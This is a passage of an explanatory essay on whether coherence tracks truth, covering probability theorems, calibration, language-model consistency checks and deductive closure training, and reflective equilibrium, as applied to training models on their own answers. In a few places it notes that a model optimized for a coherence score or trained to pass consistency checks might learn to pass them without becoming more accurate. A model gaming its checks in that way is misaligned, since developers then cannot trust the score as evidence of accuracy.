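Suppose that Tweety is one of 1,000 animals in a park. Of these, 200 are birds, of which 12 cannot fly, and 10 of those 12 are penguins. Another 700 animals are neither birds nor able to fly. Shogenji's ratio is 0.08 for the claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly. Adding the claim that Tweety is a penguin raises the ratio to 7.0 but lowers the probability that all the claims are true from 1.2 percent to 1 percent, because two of the flightless birds are not penguins.

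Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that the probability should take into account the fact that Jane, Carl and Rick made these reports. Suppose that their reports are conditionally independent, and that each person is ten times as likely to make the report if it is true as if it is false. After hearing Jane and Carl, the probability that both are right is 12 percent. After hearing Rick too, the probability that all three are right is 52 percent. The larger set is both more coherent and more probable, so Klein and Warfield have not shown that coherence fails to track truth.

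Klein and Warfield's argument poses little threat to self-training, because a developer usually compares labelings of the same questions. The reply to it is more of a problem, because it depends on Rick having made his report without trying to make the other two fit. If someone had searched for a word to reconcile Jane's report with Carl's and found "penguin", we would learn nothing new about Tweety. Olsson uses the term "propositional fallacy" for applying coherence to claims that nobody has reported. A search for the most coherent labeling comes close to this fallacy, since it tries out labels and keeps them partly because they fit.

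### Two impossibility theorems

A coherence measure is truth conducive when a higher score implies a higher probability of truth, other things equal. The witness cases show that this requires each report to have some credibility of its own and the reports to be conditionally independent. Reliability must also be held fixed, so that a coherent story from liars isn't compared with a less coherent one from honest people. Two theorems show that even under these conditions, no measure is truth conducive in general.

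#### Bovens and Hartmann

Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published their theorem in a 2003 book. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a short version, according to which four plausible principles cannot all be true:

1. **Holism.** Coherence applies to sets of claims of any size.
2. **Ordering.** Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons form a consistent ranking.
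3. **Probabilism.** The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it.
4. **Separability.** Other things equal, the more coherent a set is, the more confident we should be that it is true.

Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n claims are false. Let x be the probability of a report if its claim is false, divided by its probability if the claim is true. A smaller x means a more reliable witness. If all the witnesses are equally reliable,

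P(all true | reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

The proof consists of two sets of claims that change places when x changes:

| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false | P(all true) when x = 0.1 | P(all true) when x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main risk is that one claim is false, which is less likely for T than for S. Poor witnesses are fairly likely to make two mistakes, and T is much more likely than S to contain two false claims. By the third principle, a set's coherence does not depend on the witnesses. The fourth principle therefore fails for good witnesses if S is the more coherent set, and for poor witnesses if T is.

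Both sets have a joint probability of 0.05 before the reports. Bovens and Hartmann chose equal values because a critic might want to hold prior plausibility fixed as well as reliability. Holding both fixed removes the problem with all the measures that existed at the time for sets of two claims, but not for sets of three.

Olsson points out a gap in Bovens and Hartmann's argument. A measure could give S and T the same score, in which case neither is more coherent and the pair is not a counterexample to the measure's truth conduciveness. On this view, Bovens and Hartmann have shown only that no measure that scores these two sets differently is truth conducive. They use a stricter standard, under which equally coherent sets must also be equally probable, so the disagreement is partly about what "truth conducive" means.

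#### Olsson

Olsson's own theorem needs only two witnesses who both report the same claim, H. Each witness is either completely reliable or completely unreliable, and r is the probability of being reliable. An unreliable witness reports H with a probability equal to h, the prior probability of H, whether or not H is true. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(H | both reports) = [h + r(1 − h)]² / [h + r²(1 − h)]

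For a fixed r, this probability is lowest when h = r/(1 + r). Above that point, a claim that was more probable before the reports is also more probable after them. Below it, the relationship reverses, because two people are unlikely to both report a very improbable claim by chance.

| | After both reports, r = 0.05 | After both reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| H has a prior probability of 0.01 | 28% | 99% |
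| H has a prior probability of 0.3 | 37% | 89% |

Since the witnesses say the same thing, any probabilistic measure of their coherence can depend only on h. Suppose a measure gives different scores to two values of h, both below one half. Olsson can always choose an r small enough to put the turning point below both values, or large enough to put it above both. After the testimony, the claim that started out more probable is still the more probable one under one choice of r, but the less probable one under the other, so the measure ranks the two claims wrongly in one of the cases. A further step covers values of h above one half.

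The only measures that avoid this problem are those that give every case of complete agreement the same score. Relative overlap is one of them, since it always scores complete agreement as 1. But the probability of H after the reports varies greatly across these cases, and a constant score gives no information about it.

Olsson also notes that a truth-conducive measure would not have been enough for C. I. Lewis, who wanted high coherence to imply a high probability of truth even if the sources were only slightly reliable. A developer has a similar need, because one labeling can be more likely to be true than another and still not be good enough to train on.

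#### Where this leaves joint probability

Joint probability fails Olsson's test because in his example it equals h. But a pretrained model that labels a set of questions has no separate witness reports to take into account. Its evidence is the pretraining text, which has already shaped its probabilities. The joint probability of a labeling is the model's own probability that every label is correct. If one accepts the model's probabilities, a higher score therefore means a higher probability of truth by definition. This makes joint probability the easiest measure to defend as a training score, even though philosophers reject it as an account of coherence. The defense depends entirely on how good the model's probabilities are.

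Even if a model's probabilities are perfect, the labeling with the highest joint probability may not be the best choice. It has the best chance of getting every answer right, but for a thousand questions that chance is usually tiny, and a developer would normally prefer as many right answers as possible. In Qiu and colleagues' sauce example, the most probable pair is mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, with an expected 0.6 correct answers. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is a less probable pair, but each answer has a 35 percent chance of being right, so the expected number is 0.7.

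### Replies to the theorems

People rely on coherence in courtrooms and in science, and it would be strange if this were simply a mistake. Philosophers have tried to explain why it works despite the theorems, but few of their explanations apply when someone is deliberately raising the coherence score.

#### A sign of reliable sources

Coherence may be better evidence that witnesses are reliable than that their claims are true. In Olsson's example with r = 0.05, agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.01 raises each witness's chance of being reliable from 5 percent to 24 percent, while agreement on a claim with a prior of 0.3 raises it only to 5.6 percent. Shogenji's ratio is 100 for the first claim and 3.3 for the second, so it is higher where the witnesses are more likely to be reliable, even though the second claim is more likely to be true.

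Olsson and Stefan Schubert proved in 2007 that the ratio tracks reliability in some restricted cases like this one. Schubert (2012) then proved that no measure does so in general.

This reply could help a developer choose between several models before training any of them on the score. If one model's answers to related questions support each other much better than another model's do, that is some reason to trust the first model more. After training on the score, the same result has another explanation, because training would have made the answers more coherent whether or not the model was reliable.

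#### Right in most cases

Staffan Angere used computer simulations to test how often coherence and truth go together. For almost all the measures independently established in the literature, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, though some measures did better than others. This is consistent with the theorems, since proving them takes only one counterexample. The result probably explains much of why coherence reasoning works in everyday life, where people compare a few stories that they did not design to be coherent.

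Unlike a simulation, training searches for the labelings with the highest score. A score that badly overrated only one labeling in a million would look excellent in a simulation. But there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to label 1,000 true-or-false questions, so it would overrate about 10²⁹⁵ of them, and a search for the highest score would favor those labelings, resulting in over-optimization. Angere's finding supports using coherence to compare a few labelings produced by other means, or to make a small number of improvements, but it gives little support to maximizing coherence.

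William Roche has shown that if a set of claims is coherent, assuming that it is coherent raises the probability of each claim in it. The increase may be very small, and Roche thinks the result should not comfort coherentists much.

#### Disputed assumptions

Other philosophers reject an assumption of the theorems. Michael Huemer objects to the usual definition of independence, as he did in the debate about witnesses, and doubts that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these assumptions hard to give up, because the usual definition of independence is useful in many fields and nearly everyone who writes about coherence treats it as a property of the reports' content.

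We give up less if we argue about what "other things equal" should cover, and Douven (2007) is among those who question the assumptions, which seem uncontentious at first. A measure has fewer ways to fail if we hold more things fixed, but if we hold enough fixed, coherence becomes truth conducive by definition and the claim is no longer interesting.

Bovens and Hartmann would give up the second principle, Ordering. A doctor may be able to say that symptoms pointing to one disease are more coherent than symptoms that rarely occur together, yet be unable to rank two complicated sets in which some symptoms support one another and others conflict. In *Coherence* (2004), Bovens and Hartmann construct a partial ranking that leaves such pairs uncompared and is truth conducive for the rest. Elsewhere, they argue that describing a set's coherence takes several numbers, which no single measure can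 replace.

One could also replace probability with Paul Thagard's network of explanations. Olsson doubts this would help, because one can in principle translate between the two frameworks. Thagard is unsure whether anyone can measure how coherent a theory is, or even put a number on the claim that Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism.

Most of this is of little use to a developer. A search algorithm has to decide whether to accept each change, and it sometimes couldn't do so with only a partial ranking. Holding reliability fixed helps only if the developer knows how reliable the answers are, because which set is better depends on x. A developer who knew x and had good prior probabilities could use Bovens and Hartmann's formula to calculate the probability of truth directly, without a measure of coherence.

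#### Incoherence as a warning

Olsson thinks that coherence cannot establish truth, but that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. If a model's answers include both that a bridge opened in 1932 and that a car crossed it in 1925, at least one of those answers needs checking. Using incoherence this way requires no measure of coherence and no assumption that the remaining answers are true.

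This reply is the most useful one for a developer, but optimization can undermine it too. If training penalizes contradictions, the model can remove the contradiction between the two dates by changing either the wrong date or the right one, and the warning disappears either way. It would be safer to keep some consistency checks out of the training score and treat a failure as a reason to look for outside evidence. A developer would learn less from a pass than from a failure, because a model that gives the same wrong date for the bridge every time would also pass.

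## What obeying the rules of probability guarantees

The theorems about probabilistic coherence are more encouraging than philosophers' theorems about mutual support, which are mostly negative. Anyone who breaks the rules of probability can, without learning any new facts, work out a change that is certain to make her probabilities more accurate overall. This could help a developer who has no labels, but the guarantee covers only some of the changes that would make the probabilities coherent, and training for consistency may well make others.

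### Sure losses

The older argument for the rules, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s, is the Dutch book. The woman who was 70 percent confident of rain and 50 percent confident of no rain would lose 20 cents in any weather by buying a ticket on each. In general, her gain from a collection of $1 tickets is

c₁(A₁ − π₁) + c₂(A₂ − π₂) + …

where each A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, each π is her probability for the event and so the price she thinks fair, and each c is the number of tickets she buys, or sells if c is negative. If her probabilities had obeyed the rules, her average gain from any collection, weighted by those probabilities, would have been zero, so no collection could have lost money in every case.

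The Dutch book shows that she would accept a bad deal, not that her beliefs are further from the truth than they need to be. She could also avoid the loss by refusing to bet.

### A better score whatever happens

The accuracy argument doesn't rely on bets. It uses the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

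| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

Her probabilities add up to 1.2. If she takes 0.1 off each, her error falls by exactly 0.02 in both kinds of weather.

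For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however the facts turn out. De Finetti proved this for squared error in 1974, and by 1998 James Joyce had used accuracy to argue that rational people obey the rules of probability. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend the result to a wide class of scores. They also prove that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every case.

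Geometry explains why. Treat each set of probabilities as a point, so that 0.7 and 0.5 become the point (0.7, 0.5). The possible truths are also points: (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the possible truths, which here form the straight line between them. Let f be an incoherent point, g the coherent point nearest to it, and v any possible truth. The angle at g between f and v is at least a right angle, because otherwise a small step from g toward v would lead to a coherent point even nearer to f. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

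(distance from v to f)² ≥ (distance from v to g)² + (distance from g to f)²

The left side is the old squared error and the first term on the right is the new one. The error therefore falls by at least the squared distance moved, which in the rain example is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

Sometimes it falls by more. Predd and colleagues give an example in which one event includes another, as rain includes heavy rain. Suppose a forecaster gives heavy rain a probability of 0.95 but any rain only 0.55. The nearest coherent forecast gives both 0.75. Predd and colleagues compare the original with a different coherent forecast, 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for any rain:

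| What happens | Error for 0.95 and 0.55 | Error for 0.75 and 0.75 | Error for 0.6 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Light rain | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| No rain | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the original in every row. The nearest one has the larger guaranteed gain, 0.08 compared with 0.035, but does worse than the other if it rains lightly.

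The result depends on how one measures error. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), a standard version of the theorem requires a score that is continuous, adds up over separate events and is strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster always expects to do best by reporting her real probabilities. Squared error has this property, but plain distance from the truth does not, because someone who is 60 percent sure of an event can lower her expected distance from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 65 percent. The guarantee also fails with plain distance. The original rain forecast has a total error of 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and no coherent forecast does better in both cases.

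### Only some repairs are safe

The last row of the rain table, 0.1 and 0.9, is as coherent as 0.6 and 0.4. If it rains, however, its error is 1.62, almost five times that of the incoherent forecast it would replace, 0.7 and 0.5. Coherent forecasts have less error than the incoherent one in both kinds of weather only if they put the chance of rain between about 0.59 and 0.61. The guarantee therefore covers the smallest repair and a few forecasts close to it, not every coherent forecast. Hofweber and colleagues make the similar point that a norm of coherence requires a person to change contradictory beliefs but does not necessarily provide a method for doing so.

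A training loss that rewards probabilities for adding up to 1 scores 0.6 and 0.4 the same as 0.1 and 0.9. The confidence term in CCS makes this worse by pushing the pair toward 0 and 1, away from the smallest change that would make it coherent. Even if a developer always makes the smallest change, the theorem guarantees no further improvement once the probabilities are coherent, because no coherent set is more accurate than another in every case.

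The guarantee also covers only the total squared error. If it rains, lowering the forecast of rain from 0.7 to 0.6 raises its squared error from 0.09 to 0.16. The total still falls because the squared error of the forecast of no rain drops by slightly more, but someone who reports only the probability of rain has no guarantee of doing better.

Other objections concern whether a guaranteed improvement is a good reason to change one's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a case from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. You know that a trick coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads, and you assign probabilities of 0.7 to heads and 0.6 to tails. Every forecast that is certain to have a lower squared error than yours gives heads a probability other than 0.7, which contradicts what you know about the coin.

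The sensible repair is to keep 0.7 for heads and lower tails to 0.3. Its error is higher than the original's if the coin lands tails (0.98 compared with 0.65), so it is not certain to help. But its average error, weighted by the coin's real chances, is 0.42, compared with 0.465 for the smallest repair and 0.51 for the original. Here, using a fact about the coin lowers average error more than relying on the guarantee, which protects against the worst case without considering how likely each case is.

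Aaron Bronfman objected that each score has its own set of safe repairs, and a change that is safe under one score may risk a large error under another. It might then be reasonable to make no change. The argument also assumes that the forecast does not influence the event. A forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, in which case we can't compare two forecasts while holding the facts fixed.

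### Certain of being well calibrated

Calibration is one test of how far a forecaster should trust his own probabilities. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which he gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities he gives. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability, and who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will pass this test in the long run.

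The theorem lets a critic choose which days to check, by any rule that uses only information available before the day in question. Let p be the share of the chosen days on which it rains and π the forecaster's average probability of rain for those days. As the number of chosen days grows without limit,

p − π → 0, with probability 1 according to the forecaster

By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's outcome minus his forecast has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened before. He therefore expects the differences to cancel out, like wins and losses in a fair game.

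Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to exceed as to fall below. By his own probabilities, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the maximum then exceeds his figure on 80 of the first 100 days, a result to which he had given a probability of less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that his figures are too low. But he must still give the next maximum an even chance of exceeding his next figure, because that figure already takes the whole record into account.

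By the same reasoning, Dawid concludes that a forecaster who recalibrates his probabilities to match his record is incoherent. Suppose it rains on only 20 percent of the days for which he says 30 percent, and he decides to say 20 percent instead. His 30 percent was already supposed to reflect everything he knew, including his record, and he can't give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Dawid nevertheless thinks that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as he would treat a statistical system built by someone else, and modify or replace them if they keep failing. The theorem made Dawid less confident that coherence is always the right standard.

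In a published comment, Joseph Kadane accepts the theorem but finds it less troubling, because it describes what the forecaster believes about the infinitely distant future, and no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about a limit. He also points out that no real person could have the probabilities the theorem assumes, since those probabilities would have to include a response to every future observation and scientific discovery. These points are a fair defense of coherence, but they don't help anyone decide whether to trust a forecaster after 100 days.

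Dawid left open whether some coherent forecaster might be well calibrated whatever the weather. Oakes (1985) showed that none could be. For any coherent way of forecasting, some possible pattern of weather would make the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it might rain on 70 percent of the days for which the forecast is 20 percent. The forecaster would be sure that no such pattern will occur.

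These results limit what a developer can learn by asking a model about its own reliability. A perfectly coherent model would be certain of its long-run calibration whether or not it was well calibrated, so its assurance would not be evidence of calibration. Real language models break the rules of probability and may therefore express doubts, but the developer still needs a record of outcomes to check whether those doubts are justified. Even a record of good calibration doesn't show that a model's forecasts are useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

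### When opinions converge

Coherence also permits very strange opinions, such as Kadane's example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Bayesians often reply that evidence will bring people's opinions together even if they start far apart. Theorems support this, but they require that people keep receiving shared evidence and that their prior probabilities rule out the same possibilities.

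Suppose two forecasters assume that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of other days. The first starts with no idea what that chance is. After n days, r of them wet, she puts the probability of rain the next day at (r + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Dawid also uses. The second starts by expecting a lot of rain, as if he had already seen 18 wet days and 2 dry ones, and puts the probability at (r + 18)/(n + 20).

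| Evidence so far | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 wet days out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 300 wet days out of 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A third forecaster, who is certain from the start that the chance of rain is at least 0.5, will never forecast a chance below that, however many dry days he sees, and he will be coherent the whole time. The first two forecasters would not converge either if one of them heard only about the wet days and did not know that the dry days were being left out.

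Forecasters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose rain comes in spells, so that it rains on 30 percent of days overall but on 60 percent of the days that follow a wet one. Because neither of the first two forecasters considered this pattern, both will still settle on 0.3 for every day. They will agree with each other and pass a simple test of calibration. Dawid notes that a critic could catch such a mistake by checking only the days after a wet day.

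Self-training adds no new evidence, so it does not meet the first requirement. These theorems therefore give no reason to expect that a model trained on its own answers will approach the truth, or that two such models will converge.

### Checking forecasts against one another

Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, but the two might still be correlated. Forecasts are a good way to test this because nobody has the correct answers yet. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of related events and tested the answers against ten rules. The negation rule, for example, requires the probabilities that an event will and will not happen to add up to 1, and the paraphrase rule requires two wordings of the same question to get the same probability.

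Their main measure of inconsistency is a graded Dutch book. It is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities in a market with logarithmic payoffs. For a model that gives an event the probability p and its negation the probability q, the profit in dollars is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

This profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is about 4 cents. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as failing if the profit is at least 1 cent, which is roughly the profit for 0.5 and 0.6. The measure is stricter near certainty. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off from 1 by 0.1, but the profit is almost 6 cents.

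They tested up to 15 forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on questions settled after the models' training data ended. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. The score here is averaged per question, so answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

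| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check gave the clearest signal, perhaps because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. The figures are imprecise because there were so few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation exists because better models are better at both tasks. Still, someone choosing between forecasters before any outcomes are known could reasonably use the conditional check.

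#### Repairing the forecasts

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their method asks the model the original question and some related ones, finds the coherent probabilities that would earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit, and returns the new probability for the original question. This is a smallest repair of the kind the theorem describes, with a logarithmic score in place of squared error. They applied it up to four times in succession to GPT-4o mini, with these results on the news questions:

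| Repaired check | Inconsistency on that check | Average inconsistency on all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Under the expected-evidence rule, the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities given each answer to another question, weighted by how likely each answer is. Adjusting the forecasts to satisfy either this rule or the paraphrase check improved accuracy slightly. Adjusting them to satisfy the negation check almost eliminated that inconsistency but made the forecasts worse. Adjusting for negation and paraphrase together raised the Brier score, where higher is worse, to 0.202. The researchers conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy.

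This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method returns only one of the repaired probabilities. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.2 and its negation 0.6, and the event does not happen. The smallest repair for squared error is 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the total error from 0.20 to 0.18. But the error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.09. If models are less accurate on negated questions than on ordinary ones, averaging the two will often increase the error on the original question. Averaging over paraphrases is more likely to cancel out random variation in the answers, and the expected-evidence repair makes the model consider a related question, which may bring in additional information.

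Adjusting probabilities to satisfy one rule can also make them violate others more. The negation repair more than doubled the inconsistency on the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131, and raised the average inconsistency over all ten checks by half. The theorem's guarantee applies to repairing the whole set of probabilities at once. A single pass through all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and Paleka and colleagues estimated that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. They also warn that a model trained to pass such checks might learn to do so without forecasting any better.

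### Training on implications and contradictions

Deductive closure training, which appeared in January 2024, over a year before ICM, uses logical consistency to choose training data. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, describe the version without outside labels as follows:

1. The model writes some statements, called seeds.
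2. For each seed, it writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
3. It gives a probability that each statement is true.
4. An algorithm finds the most probable way of labeling the statements true or false that respects the implications and contradictions.
5. The model trains on the result.

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a model gives 0.6 to the seed statement "Country music originated in the United Kingdom." It gives 0.2 to an implication of the seed, that the UK is famous for country music, and 0.9 to a contradiction, that country music originated in the United States. If the seed is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, and this labeling scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.012. If the seed is false, the best labeling makes the implication false and the contradiction true, and it scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.288. The algorithm therefore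 labels the seed false, even though the model's probability for the seed alone is above 0.5.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B, a small and now very old model, on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Accuracy rose from 71.7 percent with ordinary prompting to 83.5 percent with the full method. Without step 4, the consistency step, it reached 77.5 percent, so that step seems to have helped. But training on just the seeds, labeled with the model's own verdicts, reached 80.0 percent without any implications or contradictions, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant.

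They also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland:

| Method | Called both true | Got both right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34.4% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Seeds only | 20.4% | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Contradictions only | 12.0% | 47.6% | 72.0% |
| Full method | 19.2% | 49.6% | 73.0% |

Accuracy and consistency both improved over prompting, but the version that called both claims true least often was not the most accurate. Judging by the figures, the full method also increased the share of pairs in which the model called both claims false, from 18.4 to 27.6 percent, so part of the apparent gain in consistency came from the model saying "false" more often. Calling both claims false is not a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up somewhere else, but one of the two answers is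 still wrong.

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves the answer to a question under two conditions. The model's answers to related questions must be right often enough, and seeing a correct one must help enough with the original question. If the related answers are right at least 80 percent of the time, a correct one must raise the chance of a right answer by a factor of 1.25, for example from 60 to 75 percent. The simplified version leaves out the consistency step, so the proven improvement depends on what the model already gets right rather than on consistency.

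The method can also start from statements that a person supplies and declares true. In one test these statements were deliberately false, and making the model more consistent led it to adopt more of their consequences. After ordinary training on ten such statements, the model gave the answers that followed from them 0.7 percent of the time. When it also trained on implications it had worked out by combining the statements with related facts, it did so 41.7 percent of the time.

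## Coherence of values and moral judgments

Coherentism has more support in moral philosophy than elsewhere, perhaps because we can't check the claim that lying is sometimes right against historical records, as we can a claim about where country music began. Moral philosophers mostly test their views by seeing how well those views fit together, and a developer who wants a model to have good values must decide how far to trust that test.

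### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s for rules of inference. We accept an inference because it follows a good rule, and we accept a rule because it leads to inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we amend the rule or reject the inference, depending on which we are more willing to give up. Goodman called this circle virtuous. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium applies the same method to ethics.

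Rawls started from considered judgments, which Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as judgments people make with confidence when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. Suppose someone judges that a rescuer who can reach only one of two sinking boats should go to the one with more people, and she adopts the principle that one should always save as many lives as possible. But this principle also requires a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs could save five others, which she thinks is wrong. She can restrict the principle or accept that the killing is right, and must then test the result on further cases.

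In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match her initial moral judgments and makes only minor changes to those judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about topics such as psychology and personal identity. She may revise any of her judgments.

Norman Daniels added that the background theories need some support that doesn't come from the beliefs they are used to defend. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, concludes from this that nobody is responsible for their choices, and then uses that conclusion to defend the original belief. The theory of responsibility gives the belief no further support, just as a witness who only repeats another's report adds no evidence.

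### Bad judgments in a tidier form

The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that the method may be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a similar objection, using the example of a person who judges that killing at random is morally required. If this person is calm, informed and confident, the judgment counts as considered, and they could adjust the rest of their views to fit it.

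One response is to exclude unjustified judgments at the start. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this, because deciding which judgments are unjustified requires the theories that the method is meant to assess. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight compares the random killer to a scientist unshakably committed to creationism, whose findings may be unreasonable even if he appears to follow scientific procedure. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because other scientists can cite fossils as evidence against creationism, and it is less clear what would count as evidence against the killer's moral judgments.

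In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) reply that no account of justification can turn arbitrary input into sensible results. They argue that wide reflective equilibrium can still correct many mistakes. Someone who expects a coin to land heads after a run of tails may have a principle that fits this expectation, but both conflict with probability theory. Someone with hopelessly conflicting judgments may never reach an equilibrium, in which case the method justifies nothing.

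Beisbart and Brun also deny that the method is purely coherentist, and defend a weak foundationalism in which some of the judgments that survive must have credibility of their own. Critics object that this confuses believing something with having reason to believe it. Beisbart and Brun answer that people can judge credibility reasonably well, and that anyone who is not a skeptic has to assume so. This seems right for perception, because we can often check what someone saw, but much of the dispute about morality is over whether people can judge credibility well there.

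*A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that starting from what seems most likely to be true is defensible and unavoidable. That is a good answer to a critic who has no other method to offer. But a developer examining a model's beliefs is in a different position from someone examining her own, because what seems true to the model may seem plainly false to the developer.

### A formal model

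Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into an algorithm. A person has a set of commitments and a theory, and the algorithm scores the two together:

score = α₁ · account + α₂ · systematicity + α₃ · faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness measures how many of their initial commitments the person has kept. The score is a weighted sum of these three measures, with weights α that add up to 1. The algorithm holds the commitments fixed and finds the best theory, then holds the theory fixed and finds the best commitments, repeating until nothing changes. The algorithm always stops because the score never falls and there are finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

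An invented example shows what can go wrong. A slaveholder thinks it is wrong to imprison an innocent neighbor, wrong to kidnap a traveler, and permissible to own a slave. One theory has a single principle, that everyone has a right to liberty. A second theory has two, that free people have this right and that slaves do not. In this simplified version, account is the share of the three judgments that the theory matches, faithfulness is the share of the original judgments that remain, and systematicity is 1 for one principle and 0.75 for two. The last two columns list the weights in the order they appear in the formula.

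| Final view | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a right to liberty, and slavery is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Free people have a right to liberty, and slavery is permissible | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With the first weights, the antislavery view has the higher score, but the slaveholder never reaches it. The algorithm first looks for the theory that best fits his existing judgments. The principle of liberty for everyone conflicts with one of them, so it scores 0.87. The other theory fits them all and scores 0.90, so he adopts it and the process stops. To reach the higher-scoring view, he would have to change his principle and his judgment about slavery together. With the second weights, the proslavery view has the higher score. Coherence alone does not determine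 which weights he should use.

Beisbart and colleagues report that in their simulations the process can improve a person's commitments, so the slaveholder's case is not inevitable. But people who start with different commitments may well reach different equilibria. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used another model, in which every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

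### Whether incoherence exposed slavery

Qiu and colleagues give coherence a large role in moral progress. They compare the discovery that slavery conflicts with human rights to the discovery of special relativity, which arose from an inconsistency between the fixed speed of light and the behavior of fast-moving objects. They suggest that a strong reasoning model, given enough time to think about everything in its pretraining data, could find the belief system that most coherently explains the world.

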